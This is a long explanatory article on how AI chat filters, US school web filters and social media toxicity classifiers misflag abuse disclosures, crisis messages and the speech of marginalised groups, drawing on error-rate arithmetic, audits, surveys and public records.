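# How AI input filters fail victims, researchers and people in crisis

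## What an input filter does and the two ways it can fail a user

An input filter is a check that a chat system runs on a user's message before the main AI model answers. If the filter flags the message as belonging to a restricted category, such as sexual content, violence, self-harm or computer hacking, the system usually blocks it, and the user gets an error or a stock sentence instead of a real answer. OpenAI runs such filters on ChatGPT, and Anthropic runs them on Claude. Microsoft and Amazon offer them to companies that build chatbots on rented models.

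Harmful and harmless messages use many of the same words. A message containing the word "rape" may come from someone who wants pornography or from someone who was raped last month. Questions about malware come from criminals and from people whose job is to stop them. A filter that checks only the text of one message often has very little information to tell harmful messages from harmless ones.

There are still decent reasons to have filters. They cost little. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a developer whose filter blocks a prompt pays for the check but not for the main model. Filters are also fast, since AWS runs the separate checks at the same time. And they catch harmful requests that the main model would answer. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) attached different safety classifiers to language models acting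 as clinicians and tested them with adversarial users over many turns. Fewer harmful exchanges got through with classifiers built for mental health than with general-purpose ones, which would be very unlikely if the main models refused everything harmful on their own.

### One message through the layers

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a man she knows raped her in March and that the police want a written statement. She asks what to put in it and how much detail to give. A system with all the common layers handles her message in five stages, though many systems lack one or two of them.

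The crudest layer is a keyword block, which checks the message against a list. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one that looks for exact matches. If "raped" is on the list, the filter blocks the message regardless of the words "police" and "statement".

The message then goes to the guard model, a smaller AI classifier that labels it by category and often by severity. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that runs with the OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It has four categories of harmful content (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). The sexual category covers erotica, prostitution and acts "portrayed as an assault or a forced sexual violent act against one's will". The woman's message therefore falls into the same category as pornography. It may also be labelled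 as violence, because Microsoft allows one text to carry several labels.

What happens then depends on severity. By default Microsoft blocks anything at medium or above, in prompts and in answers. Its definitions put personal accounts of trauma with some graphic content at low, and detailed descriptions of rape at high. On paper, then, the woman's question passes. But a police statement about a rape *is* a detailed description of a rape. If she comes back an hour later with a draft and asks for help putting it in order, the same definitions place the draft at high, and the system blocks it. (The trained classifier may not follow the written definitions closely on any given text, in either direction.)

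Other companies define their categories differently. The violence category in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* covers glorifying or threatening violence, and the woman does neither. Its sexual category covers signs of "sexual interest, activity, or arousal", and it is unclear whether her draft would fall under it.

If the message gets past the guard model, it reaches the main model, which works from the whole conversation and the developer's instructions. The main model can answer, decline, or do some of each. Declining at this stage is a refusal, as distinct from a block by a separate filter. OpenAI trains ChatGPT towards what it calls safe completion, refusing the unsafe parts of a request and answering cautiously where it safely can. Nothing in the woman's question is unsafe to answer, and a current model would probably give her a sensible outline.

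An output filter then checks that outline. On Azure it applies the same four categories at the same default threshold, so a sample statement the model wrote to help her could trigger the filter even though her question did not. If the app displays text as the model produces it, the answer breaks off partway, and otherwise she gets no answer at all.

The last layer, account review, works on a longer timescale. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read the surrounding material, because automated systems can pick up a signal without "fully capturing intent or nuance". The staff can dismiss the flag or ban the user, who can appeal. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For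 Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) also describes a system that automatically ends chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence and may pause the account after several such chats. OpenAI tells users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean their account will be permanently closed, but it is unclear how the automatic detector treats someone who discusses the same assault night after night.

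### Why the user cannot tell which layer acted

To the woman, most of these events look alike. Azure sends the developer's software an error code and the name of the category, but the developer decides what appears on her screen. AWS gives developers a single checkbox that applies the same blocked message to prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* lists content violations and security measures as possible reasons but doesn't name the layer responsible. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, a user seeking help with personal trauma described receiving emails that threatened a ban and getting no reply when they asked what was allowed. This is one person's account, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what triggered the emails.

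The filtering layers also change over time, so the same message can be blocked one day and pass the next. AWS updates its filter models automatically. On Azure, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered.

Even a fairly informative error message can leave the user guessing what triggered the filter. Mike Loukides, who writes about technology for the publisher O'Reilly, had used Anthropic's Claude every day for a couple of months to summarise a dozen news sites. One day the task stopped with a notice that the safeguards on the model, Sonnet 5, had flagged the message. The notice added that these "intentionally broad" safeguards sometimes catch legitimate cybersecurity work, but it did not identify the offending words. Loukides asked a second Claude session, which pointed to the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the description of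 one news site. He reworded the description, but the old session kept returning the error whatever he typed, and the task ran only when he tried it in a new one. Changing sessions clearly mattered, but it is less certain that the rewording did, since he does not report trying the original description in a new Sonnet session.

Researchers also fail to separate the filter from the main model. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counts the main model's refusals and the filter's blocks together as "not answered".

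### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Underneath a flag there is usually a number. The classifier gives each message a score, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system treats the message as flagged. Azure's content safety service, for instance, scores text from 0 to 7 in each category. Microsoft's sample text for level 3 in the self-harm category is a plea for advice from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide. Wishes of self-harm come in at level 4. With a threshold between those two levels, the plea passes and the wish does not. (Developers can set the threshold themselves, though Microsoft labels the setting that flags only the most severe content "most restrictive", when in fact it lets the most through.)

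Wherever the threshold sits, the filter will make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a message that does not belong to the restricted category. A false negative is a message that does belong there and gets no flag. Three rates follow from counting them:

- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter flags.
- Recall is the share of restricted messages that the filter flags. One minus recall is the miss rate.
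- Precision is the share of all flags that fall on restricted messages.

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error: flagging benign items and missing harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had a range of models judge the same test items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. A survivor and a police officer would each clearly prefer a different one of these two models.

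Precision depends on how common harmful messages are. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the five models in Hu's main ranking, had a recall of about 92.5% and a false-positive rate of about 27%. On a half-harmful test set, that gives a precision of roughly 77%. If only 1% of ordinary traffic were harmful, then out of 10,000 messages the same model would flag about 92 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,700 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, and its precision would drop to around 3%. Hu found that dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but any filter's precision falls when the messages it looks for are rare.

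Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. As Loukides puts the point, the only way to be sure of stopping everything dangerous is to reject everything. Hu writes the trade as a cost:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss}$$

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss. Someone has to choose λ because it can't be measured. A very large λ is easy to defend for requests that could help to build a biological weapon. The formula also has a single FA term, so wrongly blocking a news digest counts the same as wrongly blocking a disclosure of abuse.

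### A wrong flag and a wrong action

A filter can fail a person by misclassifying the message, or by classifying it correctly and then taking the wrong action, and the two failures need almost entirely different remedies.

The woman with the police statement is an example of a wrong flag. A rule against sexual content exists to keep out erotica and exploitation, and her account of a crime is neither. In a milder example from Hu, someone recalls that coming out to their parents was the hardest and most freeing thing they had ever done. The models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it as unsafe, while Gemma-2-9B let it through. Farinhas and colleagues attribute such errors to general-purpose guard models learning to detect the presence of a sensitive topic. Their scheme, developed with clinical psychologists, counts a disclosure of past trauma as safe if there is no sign of present risk.

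Microsoft's sexual category includes depictions of assault, so a flag on the woman's draft is correct by Microsoft's own definitions and would be counted as correct in a test based on them. Better training would not help her, because the mistake is in how the category was defined. Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on whether the tester goes by the written definition or by the purpose of the restriction, and it is rarely clear from published error rates which one the tester used.

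A filter can also flag a message correctly and then take the wrong action. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to die. Microsoft's definitions place wishes about suicide at medium severity in the self-harm category, and the flag is correct because he is at risk. The default action is to block the message. The developer's software receives an error, for which Microsoft's guidance to developers is to "Modify the prompt and try again." Unless the developer has planned for this case and written a better response, the man gets an error message. Blocking makes good sense for abuse that urges other people to kill themselves, but the default treats the man's message the same way because both fall at the same level of the same category.

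No improvement in the classifier would fix this. The man counts as a success in every statistic above, because flagging him raises both recall and precision, and a filter with better recall would cut off more people like him.

A flag does not have to lead to a block, though. AWS lets developers choose between blocking and only recording what the filter detected. Farinhas and colleagues suggest that a flag could change the tone of the reply, bring up crisis resources or bring in a person. Some companies pass flagged messages to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback.

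The two failures can also happen together. The filter wrongly flagged Loukides's news digest, and the system then shut down his whole conversation, which blocked his attempt to save the corrected file. He grants that scoring a whole conversation can be useful, because a series of innocent-looking steps can add up to an attack. But the shutdown was far out of proportion to the message that triggered it.

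### How a low overall rate can hide a high one

Operators like to quote one false-positive rate for all legitimate messages. That figure is a weighted average. If group *g* makes up a share $s_g$ of legitimate messages, and the filter flags a fraction $r_g$ of that group's messages, then

$$r = \sum_g s_g\, r_g$$

and a small group can have a terrible rate without moving the total much.

In an invented example, 1% of legitimate messages are disclosures, in which people describe their own abuse, self-harm or distress. The filter flags 20% of disclosures and 0.1% of other legitimate messages. Out of 100,000 legitimate messages, it therefore flags 200 of the 1,000 disclosures and 99 of the other 99,000 messages. It stops one disclosure in five, and disclosures make up about two thirds of its false positives (200 of 299). Yet its overall false positive rate is about 0.3%, which would look excellent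 in a product announcement.

Several things follow. If engineers halve the error rate on ordinary messages, the overall rate drops to about 0.25% and people making disclosures gain nothing. Random testing will barely register the problem, since a sample of 1,000 legitimate messages contains about ten disclosures and perhaps two wrongly flagged ones. And people seldom disclose in a single message. If each of ten messages ran an independent 20% risk, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 11%. (In practice the risks are not independent, since someone whose first message passes probably writes in a way that the filter tolerates.)

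Published tests show the same pattern as these invented numbers. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its family of guard models intercepted on average between 3.7% and 5.1% of ordinary benign text queries. On two test sets that measure over-refusal of harmless prompts, one version intercepted about 6%, and the others between 13.6% and 15.4%. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested a detector for prompts that combine images and text. The detector wrongly flagged 18% of benign questions with sensitive wording, but under 4% of benign questions that merely fitted their image badly. Rival detectors in the same test flagged between 45% and 82% of the sensitively worded questions. None of these prompts is a real disclosure, so the figures show only that the filters flag harmless messages with alarming words more often than harmless messages in general.

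Filters can also become more likely to flag a harmless prompt as the number of trigger words in it rises. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack an AI system. The false-positive rate of one model, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. A statement to the police about a rape will contain many more than three words of the kind that a sexual-content filter looks for. Two of the models in that test, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none of the prompts, so the effect is avoidable. However, ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items in Hu's tests, at least partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

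Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and warns that false-positive rates may vary in others, but gives no figures. Hu reports no breakdown by group or dialect. A developer who wants to know how a filter handles disclosures will have to collect some, with the care such material needs, and count how many the filter blocks.

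## School web filters that blocked searches for help

Public schools in the United States have filtered students' internet access for more than twenty years, and their filters keep logs. Journalists can request those logs under public records laws, which do not cover the companies that run chatbots. Schools are therefore one of the few places where outsiders can see what a filter blocked.

A school web filter is simpler than the filters around a chat model. It checks the address or search words that a student's browser sends, and if a rule matches, it shows the student a notice instead of the page.

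In December 2023, WIRED published an investigation based on 36 gigabytes of such logs from Albuquerque Public Schools in New Mexico. The logs contained more than 117 million blocking records, including some of attempts to reach help with suicide prevention. The journalist Todd Feathers had asked the district for every web domain its filter had blocked since January 2022 and every search term it had blocked or flagged, with the reason but without names or email addresses (*District blocked domains*, 2023). The district called the request excessively burdensome and predicted it would take months of work, but eventually shared a folder of records.

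Logs without names record that the filter stopped somebody from opening a suicide prevention page, but not whether that person was in danger, writing a health essay or looking for a leaflet to give to a friend. The filter could not distinguish between these cases either.

### Matching letters

WIRED reported a keyword block on the string "avery" that also caught the word "slavery". It works like this:

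1. Someone at the vendor or in the district puts "avery" on a list.
2. A student looks up slavery for a history lesson, and the browser sends out a request with that word in it.
3. The filter compares the listed string with the request, starting at each letter in turn. From the third letter of "slavery" onwards, all five letters match.
4. The filter has no rule about where words begin and end, so this counts as a hit, and the student gets the block notice.

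Programmers call this substring matching, and school filters still seem to use it. In September 2026 a parent in the Richardson Independent School District, in Texas, complained that a district device had blocked her son's search for "Trump", which he needed for an assignment. She said searches for Biden, Harris and Epstein went through, according to WBAP's *Richardson ISD Filter Flags Trump* (2026). The district explained that the filter had detected "rum", according to WBAP's *SBOE Member* (2026). This is plausible, because Richardson ISD's *Internet Content Filtering Information* (2024) lists alcohol among the blocked categories and none of the names that got through contains "rum".

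This explanation may be incomplete, though. A bare rule on "rum" would also block "drum", "forum" and "spectrum", and a school would surely notice that within a day. The rule may have been new or had other conditions. People tend to guess at the motive behind a rule they can't inspect. A member of the state board of education had already declared that filters "cannot be one-sided", and WBAP's *Software Behind Richardson ISD Trump Block Has Obama Official* (2026) was looking into the board affiliations of the vendor, GoGuardian.

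Substring errors are easy to fix by requiring the listed string to stand alone as a word, and the AWS word filter for chatbots already looks for exact matches. But this fix doesn't help people whose searches contain the listed word itself. If a district lists "suicidal" and a school counsellor searches for ways to help a suicidal student, the filter still blocks the search because the word matches exactly. The district presumably listed the word to keep children away from pages that encourage suicide, but people trying to keep a student alive search for it too.

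A filter can also block an entire article because of one word. The Nevada student newspaper Southwest Shadow complained in an editorial, *The Problems with Clark County's Internet Monitoring* (2023), that GoGuardian had blocked one of its stories on every student device because the story named a social media company once. The editors would not print the name again, "for fear of censorship", and described the company's logo as a blue bird.

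### Sorting sites into categories

Most blocking in schools works by website category rather than by keyword. According to The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), the fullest study of these filters, vendors sort websites into categories such as games, news or weapons, and districts choose which categories to block. Districts often choose without knowing everything the categories contain, because vendors treat the lists as proprietary. When a teacher complains about a particular site, the district can add it to a custom category of exceptions.

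So two organisations decide whether a page opens, and neither of them knows anything about the student who asked for it.

The Rockwood School District, near St. Louis, used a web filter called ContentKeeper from the company Impero. Its "human sexuality" category included support sites, advocacy groups and entertainment news for LGBTQ+ readers. Rockwood's logs listed almost 50 sites in this category, none of which hosted pornographic images. One was the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention resources to LGBTQ+ young people. Rockwood had unblocked it for high school students after individual requests, but kept it blocked for younger students. Grace Steldt, a Rockwood student, remembered that her eighth-grade teacher had a Trevor Project poster on the classroom wall, though the school's network would have blocked the site.

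The Trevor Project fits the vendor's definition of "human sexuality", so a more accurate classifier would have put it in the same category. The district's mistake was blocking the site because of that label. A chat system can make a similar mistake when it correctly flags a man who says he wants to die and then shows him an error message.

The filter vendor Impero did not respond to The Markup's calls and emails. Securly, whose filter runs in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category for sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites that contain no pornography. Its vice president of marketing, Joshua Mukai, said the category helps schools avoid overblocking, since they can allow such sites for suitable age groups. His argument is reasonable because if sex education and pornography shared one category, a district would have to allow both or block both. The Markup's *How We Investigated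 Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) reports that Seattle used Securly and left "sexual content" open. But the same setting would let another district block the whole category without looking at a single site. Two other vendors, iboss and Lightspeed, had dropped comparable categories after a campaign that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began in 2011.

A district can reverse its choice, but slowly. In the 2018–19 school year, the same ContentKeeper category blocked Cameron Samuels, a ninth grader in Katy, Texas, from opening the Trevor Project's site. Samuels challenged the category as a senior with help from the ACLU of Texas, lost before the district's administrators, and won on appeal to the school board, which unblocked the category for high schools only. A months-long appeal is a reasonable way to settle a policy, but it doesn't help a teenager who needs the page that night.

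### What the logs and surveys can support

The Markup asked 26 districts in 14 states for about a month of blocking records. Ten released nothing. Nine of those cited cybersecurity, and the tenth, Alpine School District in Utah, replied that it did not have the records and would not create them. The other 16 districts, in 11 states, released records. Five gave both the blocked addresses and their categories, three gave only addresses, and eight gave only categories, which did not show whether the filter had blocked any particular site.

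The 16 districts logged over 1.9 billion blocks in a month. That total overstates how often students were blocked, because it includes ads and images blocked within pages that otherwise loaded, as well as blocks on guest accounts, which often have stricter settings than student accounts. Officials in Rockwood and in Manatee County, Florida, said that only guests were blocked from sites such as cdc.gov and stopbullying.gov. Albuquerque's 117 million records are probably inflated for some of the same reasons. The Markup also began with the 15 districts that had banned the most library books, so its sample is hardly typical of American schools.

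The records do show that these filters can block a range of legitimate material. Eight of the 13 districts that released categories had blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion". Most blocks were of games and social media, while pornography and nudity were not among the ten most-blocked categories in any district. The Markup takes this as a sign that filtering has drifted far from its original purpose. But counts of blocked attempts are a poor guide to pornography at school, because students seldom try to open sites they know are blocked.

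 The low count is at least partly a measure of how well the block is known.

*Out of Step* (2025), by Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, reports on surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation in Washington. Between June and August 2024, CDT polled nationally representative samples of 1,316 high school students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. Among those whose schools used filters, 71% of teachers and 68% of students said a filter had kept students from content they needed for an assignment in the past school year. Of the students, 46% said it had happened three or more times.

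Those percentages do not establish a trend. In CDT's 2023 survey, 57% of teachers said that filters make assignments harder to complete, but that was a different question, and the rise to 71% may come from the wording. The survey also asked whether certain material is more likely to be blocked. About half of students agreed for content on sexual orientation (51%) and reproductive health (48%), compared with 42% and 46% of teachers. The statement they responded to, given in CDT's slides for *Out of Step* (2025), begins "I feel like content that's associated with…", so the answers measure impressions, which students form mostly from the pages that failed to open.

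Neither question covers searches for help. A survey about homework can confirm that filters often block legitimate requests, but nobody has a comparable figure for students who searched for a crisis line.

### The law and the case for filtering

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in 2000, requires schools that want subsidised internet access to keep students from seeing obscene or harmful images. The Federal Communications Commission can refuse the subsidy to a district that does not filter out pornography, but the law sets no penalty for filtering too much. A district concerned only with its subsidy therefore has a strong incentive to filter as though λ, the weight on a miss in Hu's cost formula, were very large.

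However, CIPA does not require schools to filter as broadly as districts do. It concerns images, but many districts restrict words and whole subjects. The Commission said in 2011 that blocking social media sites completely was inconsistent with the law, yet most of the districts in The Markup's study did so. When the Supreme Court upheld CIPA in 2003, in a case about public libraries, it relied on users aged 17 and over being able to have a site unblocked on request. Only three of the 16 districts in The Markup's study let students ask directly, and another three took requests through teachers.

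There is still a good case for having filters. About four in five parents and students in CDT's survey thought that schools should block explicit content, which is a remarkable level of agreement between teenagers and their parents. Scott Hansen, the chief technology officer in Manatee County, told The Markup that the early filters were all terrible but necessary, and that the leading ones now categorise the web well enough that few teachers ask for changes. (Students and teachers elsewhere gave another reason for the silence: many had simply given up asking.)

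Some parents want much tighter control. *Schools are trying to block children from accessing dangerous content* (Mader, 2026) describes a second grader in California who played Minecraft and watched YouTube on his school laptop when he should have been working. His mother later founded an advocacy group. Her complaint is compatible with Samuels's, because the same filter can allow games and block a suicide prevention site.

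Workarounds make this worse. In CDT's survey, 62% of students said they had bypassed their school's filter, and 75% of teachers said their students had. Elizabeth Laird, the report's lead author, asked in The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* whether the technology does more harm than good. The answer probably differs from student to student. A student who wants to play games every day has good reason to learn a workaround, but one who nervously looks for help once may stop at the first block notice.

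A failed 2023 Texas bill would have barred schools from blocking resources on sexual assault, domestic violence and human trafficking, as well as mental health and suicide prevention resources for LGBTQ+ people.

### When the filter alerts an adult

A school can also let the page load and alert a member of staff. Many districts run monitoring software to do this, some of it from the same vendors. In Red Flag Machine's *GoGuardian*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, describes GoGuardian's flags as overbroad and inaccurate. It says administrators have to sort the real threats from the bogus ones themselves.

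Having a person review flagged searches can also put the student at risk. Among LGBTQ+ students at schools with monitoring, 18% told CDT that it had revealed their sexual orientation or gender identity, or that of a student they knew, without consent. For a student who looks up the Trevor Project in secret, an alert to the wrong adult could be worse than a block.

### The same error with more text to read

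The web address a filter checks may contain only five or six meaningful words, and filtering by category doesn't use even those. Nothing in the request states why the student is searching, so it's not surprising that filter designers relied on a word or topic to guess the purpose.

A chat filter usually has more information than a web filter. A student who tells a chatbot that a friend is suicidal and asks how to help has stated the purpose in the same sentence as the alarming word. A learned classifier can use that information, which a keyword block ignores, but general-purpose guard models often still react to the topic. Platforms that moderate public posts have made similar mistakes.

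One advantage of a web filter is that it can show people they have been blocked. Rockwood's notice named the law and the school district, so students knew whose filter had blocked them, even if they did not know which rule it had applied. Steldt did much of her eighth-grade research on trans rights on her phone, outside the school's network. Students whose only internet access comes through the school cannot do this.

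## Social media moderation and the speech of marginalised groups

Social media companies have used software to judge what people write for far longer than chatbot companies have, and researchers have spent about a decade measuring its mistakes. Much of this research concerns toxicity classifiers, models that score how rude, hateful or abusive a comment is. A platform can delete comments that score above a threshold or send them to a human moderator. Unlike school web filters, which use vendors' lists of forbidden words, toxicity classifiers learn from examples which words matter, and some of what they learn is wrong.

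### How "gay" came to count as abuse

To build such a classifier, a developer collects comments, pays people to label each one as toxic or harmless, and trains a model until its scores match the labels. Any word that is much more common in comments labelled toxic helps the model match the labels, whether or not the word is an insult.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced one such mistake at Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. They had trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing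 "gay" that were toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

So nearly six in ten comments containing "gay" were attacks of some kind, compared with one in ten comments overall. The figures, calculated the same way, were about 48% for "queer" and 11% for "black". On data like this, a model that treats "gay" as a warning sign is right more often than not, and training reinforces this. The model could have used the surrounding words, but the training data had too few friendly comments containing "gay" to make that necessary.

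The remedy was to supply the missing examples. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that each over-represented term was toxic no more often than comments in general. They then tested the model on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and added up how far the false-positive rate for each term *t* strayed from the overall rate:

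$$\sum_{t} \left| \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \right|$$

The sum fell by about 29%, and the model ranked ordinary comments almost exactly as well as before. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the balance of examples and not from the extra text. But much of the disparity remained, and the method only helps words that somebody has thought to list. The list contained 51 identity terms, so the method would not have helped with a word like "raped".

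A simpler check is to change one word in a sentence and keep the rest. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless.

### Dialect and the people who write the labels

Extra examples help only if their labels are right. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked at two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it was in African American English, a dialect used by many African Americans, though not all, and by some other people. In both collections, the more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely the workers were to label it offensive or abusive.

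Classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the pattern. One flagged as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The other wrongly labelled 26.0% of African American English tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. It also classified as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

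The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. The workers had presumably labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a model that labels nearly everything in the dialect offensive will usually match their labels. A developer who checked accuracy for each group would have concluded that the classifier favoured Black users.

Even the 46.3% is probably too low, because it takes the workers' labels as the truth. Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which workers rated 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Without any hint about the author, 42.5% of ratings of African American English tweets held that the tweet could offend someone. When the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect, this fell to 33.1%, and when they mentioned the author's likely race, to 30.1%. Some of the flags that count as correct in the first test would therefore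 be errors by the judgement of better-informed raters. (Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

The racial bias Sap and colleagues found extends beyond the two datasets they studied. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

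### Five commercial services in 2024

By 2024 the companies that sell moderation software had known about these problems for years. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, checked whether they had fixed them. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries to five services that websites can plug into their comment sections. Google and Jigsaw ran one each, and the others came from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. (The Microsoft service, Azure Content Moderator, is a separate product from the filter that Azure runs with OpenAI's models.)

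They used four collections of hateful and harmless text, and the table gives the results for two. HateXplain consists of short posts written by people, many of them openly abusive. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and its hateful items mostly avoid slurs.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless items flagged | ToxiGen: hateful items missed |
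|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Jigsaw Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

(I would not lean on OpenAI's 33%.)

 The accuracy that the audit gives for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 70%, which on an evenly split test implies a miss rate nearer 54%.

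Every service flagged at least two in five of the harmless HateXplain posts. Four of the five flagged far fewer of the harmless ToxiGen items but missed many more of the hateful ones. The services were reacting to vocabulary, so they flagged harmless posts that used the same rough words as hateful ones and missed hateful posts that were politely worded. On a third collection, of longer comments, Perspective wrongly flagged only 3%. That collection comes from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so the result may make Perspective look more accurate than it is.

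To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in the misjudged sentences and measured how the scores changed. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were responsible for much of the error. The five words that contributed most to false positives included "raped" for Google's service on HateXplain, and "child" and "breast" for Microsoft's on ToxiGen. None of these tests contained a set of abuse disclosures, so they don't show how often survivors' disclosures are wrongly flagged, but it is hard to describe sexual abuse without words of this kind.

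The errors affected some groups more than others. Of 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people, 200 were harmless, but Google's service flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. In a word-swapping test like that of Garg and colleagues, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Words for Latino people often scored lower than "white", which makes a service more likely to miss abuse aimed at Latino people. OpenAI's service had the least bias in this test.

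Some of the false positives may not be errors. Two of the researchers read 928 of them and judged that between 2% and 13%, depending on the service, were hateful. They were unsure about roughly another tenth or more. The results also cover only 2024. But the word "gay" was still raising scores seven years after Dixon and colleagues had described the problem and a partial fix.

### Who reports losing posts, and which posts

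Tests of classifiers leave out what happens to actual users. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 909 American adults about whether a social media site had taken down their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra transgender people, members of ethnic minorities and conservatives to compare groups.

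Overall, 29% of participants said they had had posts removed. The figure was 46% among transgender participants, compared with 26% among cisgender participants, and 34% among conservatives, compared with 25% among moderates. Post removals showed no statistically significant difference by race, but 16% of Black participants had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants. Transgender participants had also lost accounts about twice as often as cisgender participants, and conservatives about twice as often as moderates.

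Transgender people and conservatives reported losing different kinds of posts in a second survey, although the numbers above look similar. The survey asked 207 transgender, Black and conservative people what the sites had removed, and two researchers compared the descriptions with the sites' rules. Among conservatives, 20% described posts that the researchers judged clearly false, many of them about Covid-19, and 14% described nudity that broke the rules. Sites had removed content as "adult" that the rules allowed for 21% of transgender participants and 3% of conservatives. One transgender participant had lost a link to an educational blog about surgery, although Facebook's rules allowed nudity in that context. Another had lost videos of cats under a rule on sexual content. Black participants were more likely than the others to have lost posts about racism or racial justice.

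The distinction matters because a removal rate mixes correct removals with mistakes. Suppose a share $p_g$ of a group's posts break the rules, the platform removes a fraction $t_g$ of those, and it wrongly removes a fraction $r_g$ of the rest. The group's removal rate is then

$$q_g = p_g t_g + (1 - p_g)\, r_g$$

Suppose two hypothetical groups write 1,000 posts each. In the first, 50 posts break the rules, and the platform removes 35 of them along with 5 permitted posts. In the second, 10 posts break the rules, and the platform removes 7 of them along with 33 permitted posts. Both groups lose 40 posts, so a platform that reported only removals could claim to treat them equally. Moderators also catch 70% of the violations in each group, but the false-positive rate is 3.3% in the second group, more than six times the 0.5% in the first.

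Haimson and colleagues could not calculate $r_g$ for anyone because they had no count of the posts that stayed up. They relied on participants' own accounts of posts that nobody else could inspect. About two thirds of participants thought the platform itself had removed their post, and nearly a quarter blamed a volunteer moderator or administrator, so many of these cases may not have involved a classifier. A conservative reader could also object that the researchers, who disclose that they are all politically liberal, had to use some judgement in deciding what was misinformation about Covid-19 in 2020, although this objection is weaker for the posts about cats.

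### Posts about one's own eating disorder

Platforms have a better argument for removing posts about eating disorders than for removing posts about being gay. Some users promote anorexia as a way of life, and a vulnerable teenager who sees their posts may get worse.

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compares discussions of eating disorders on three platforms with different approaches to moderation. TikTok redirected searches for content promoting eating disorders to mental health resources, Reddit had banned forums that promoted them in 2018, and Twitter did comparatively little. The data included 2.6 million tweets, about 178,000 Reddit submissions and nearly 15,000 TikTok videos. People on all three platforms vented and received support in similar ways. On Twitter, however, material glorifying anorexia flourished in tight communities with few links to other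 users, while discussion on TikTok and Reddit was more about recovery.

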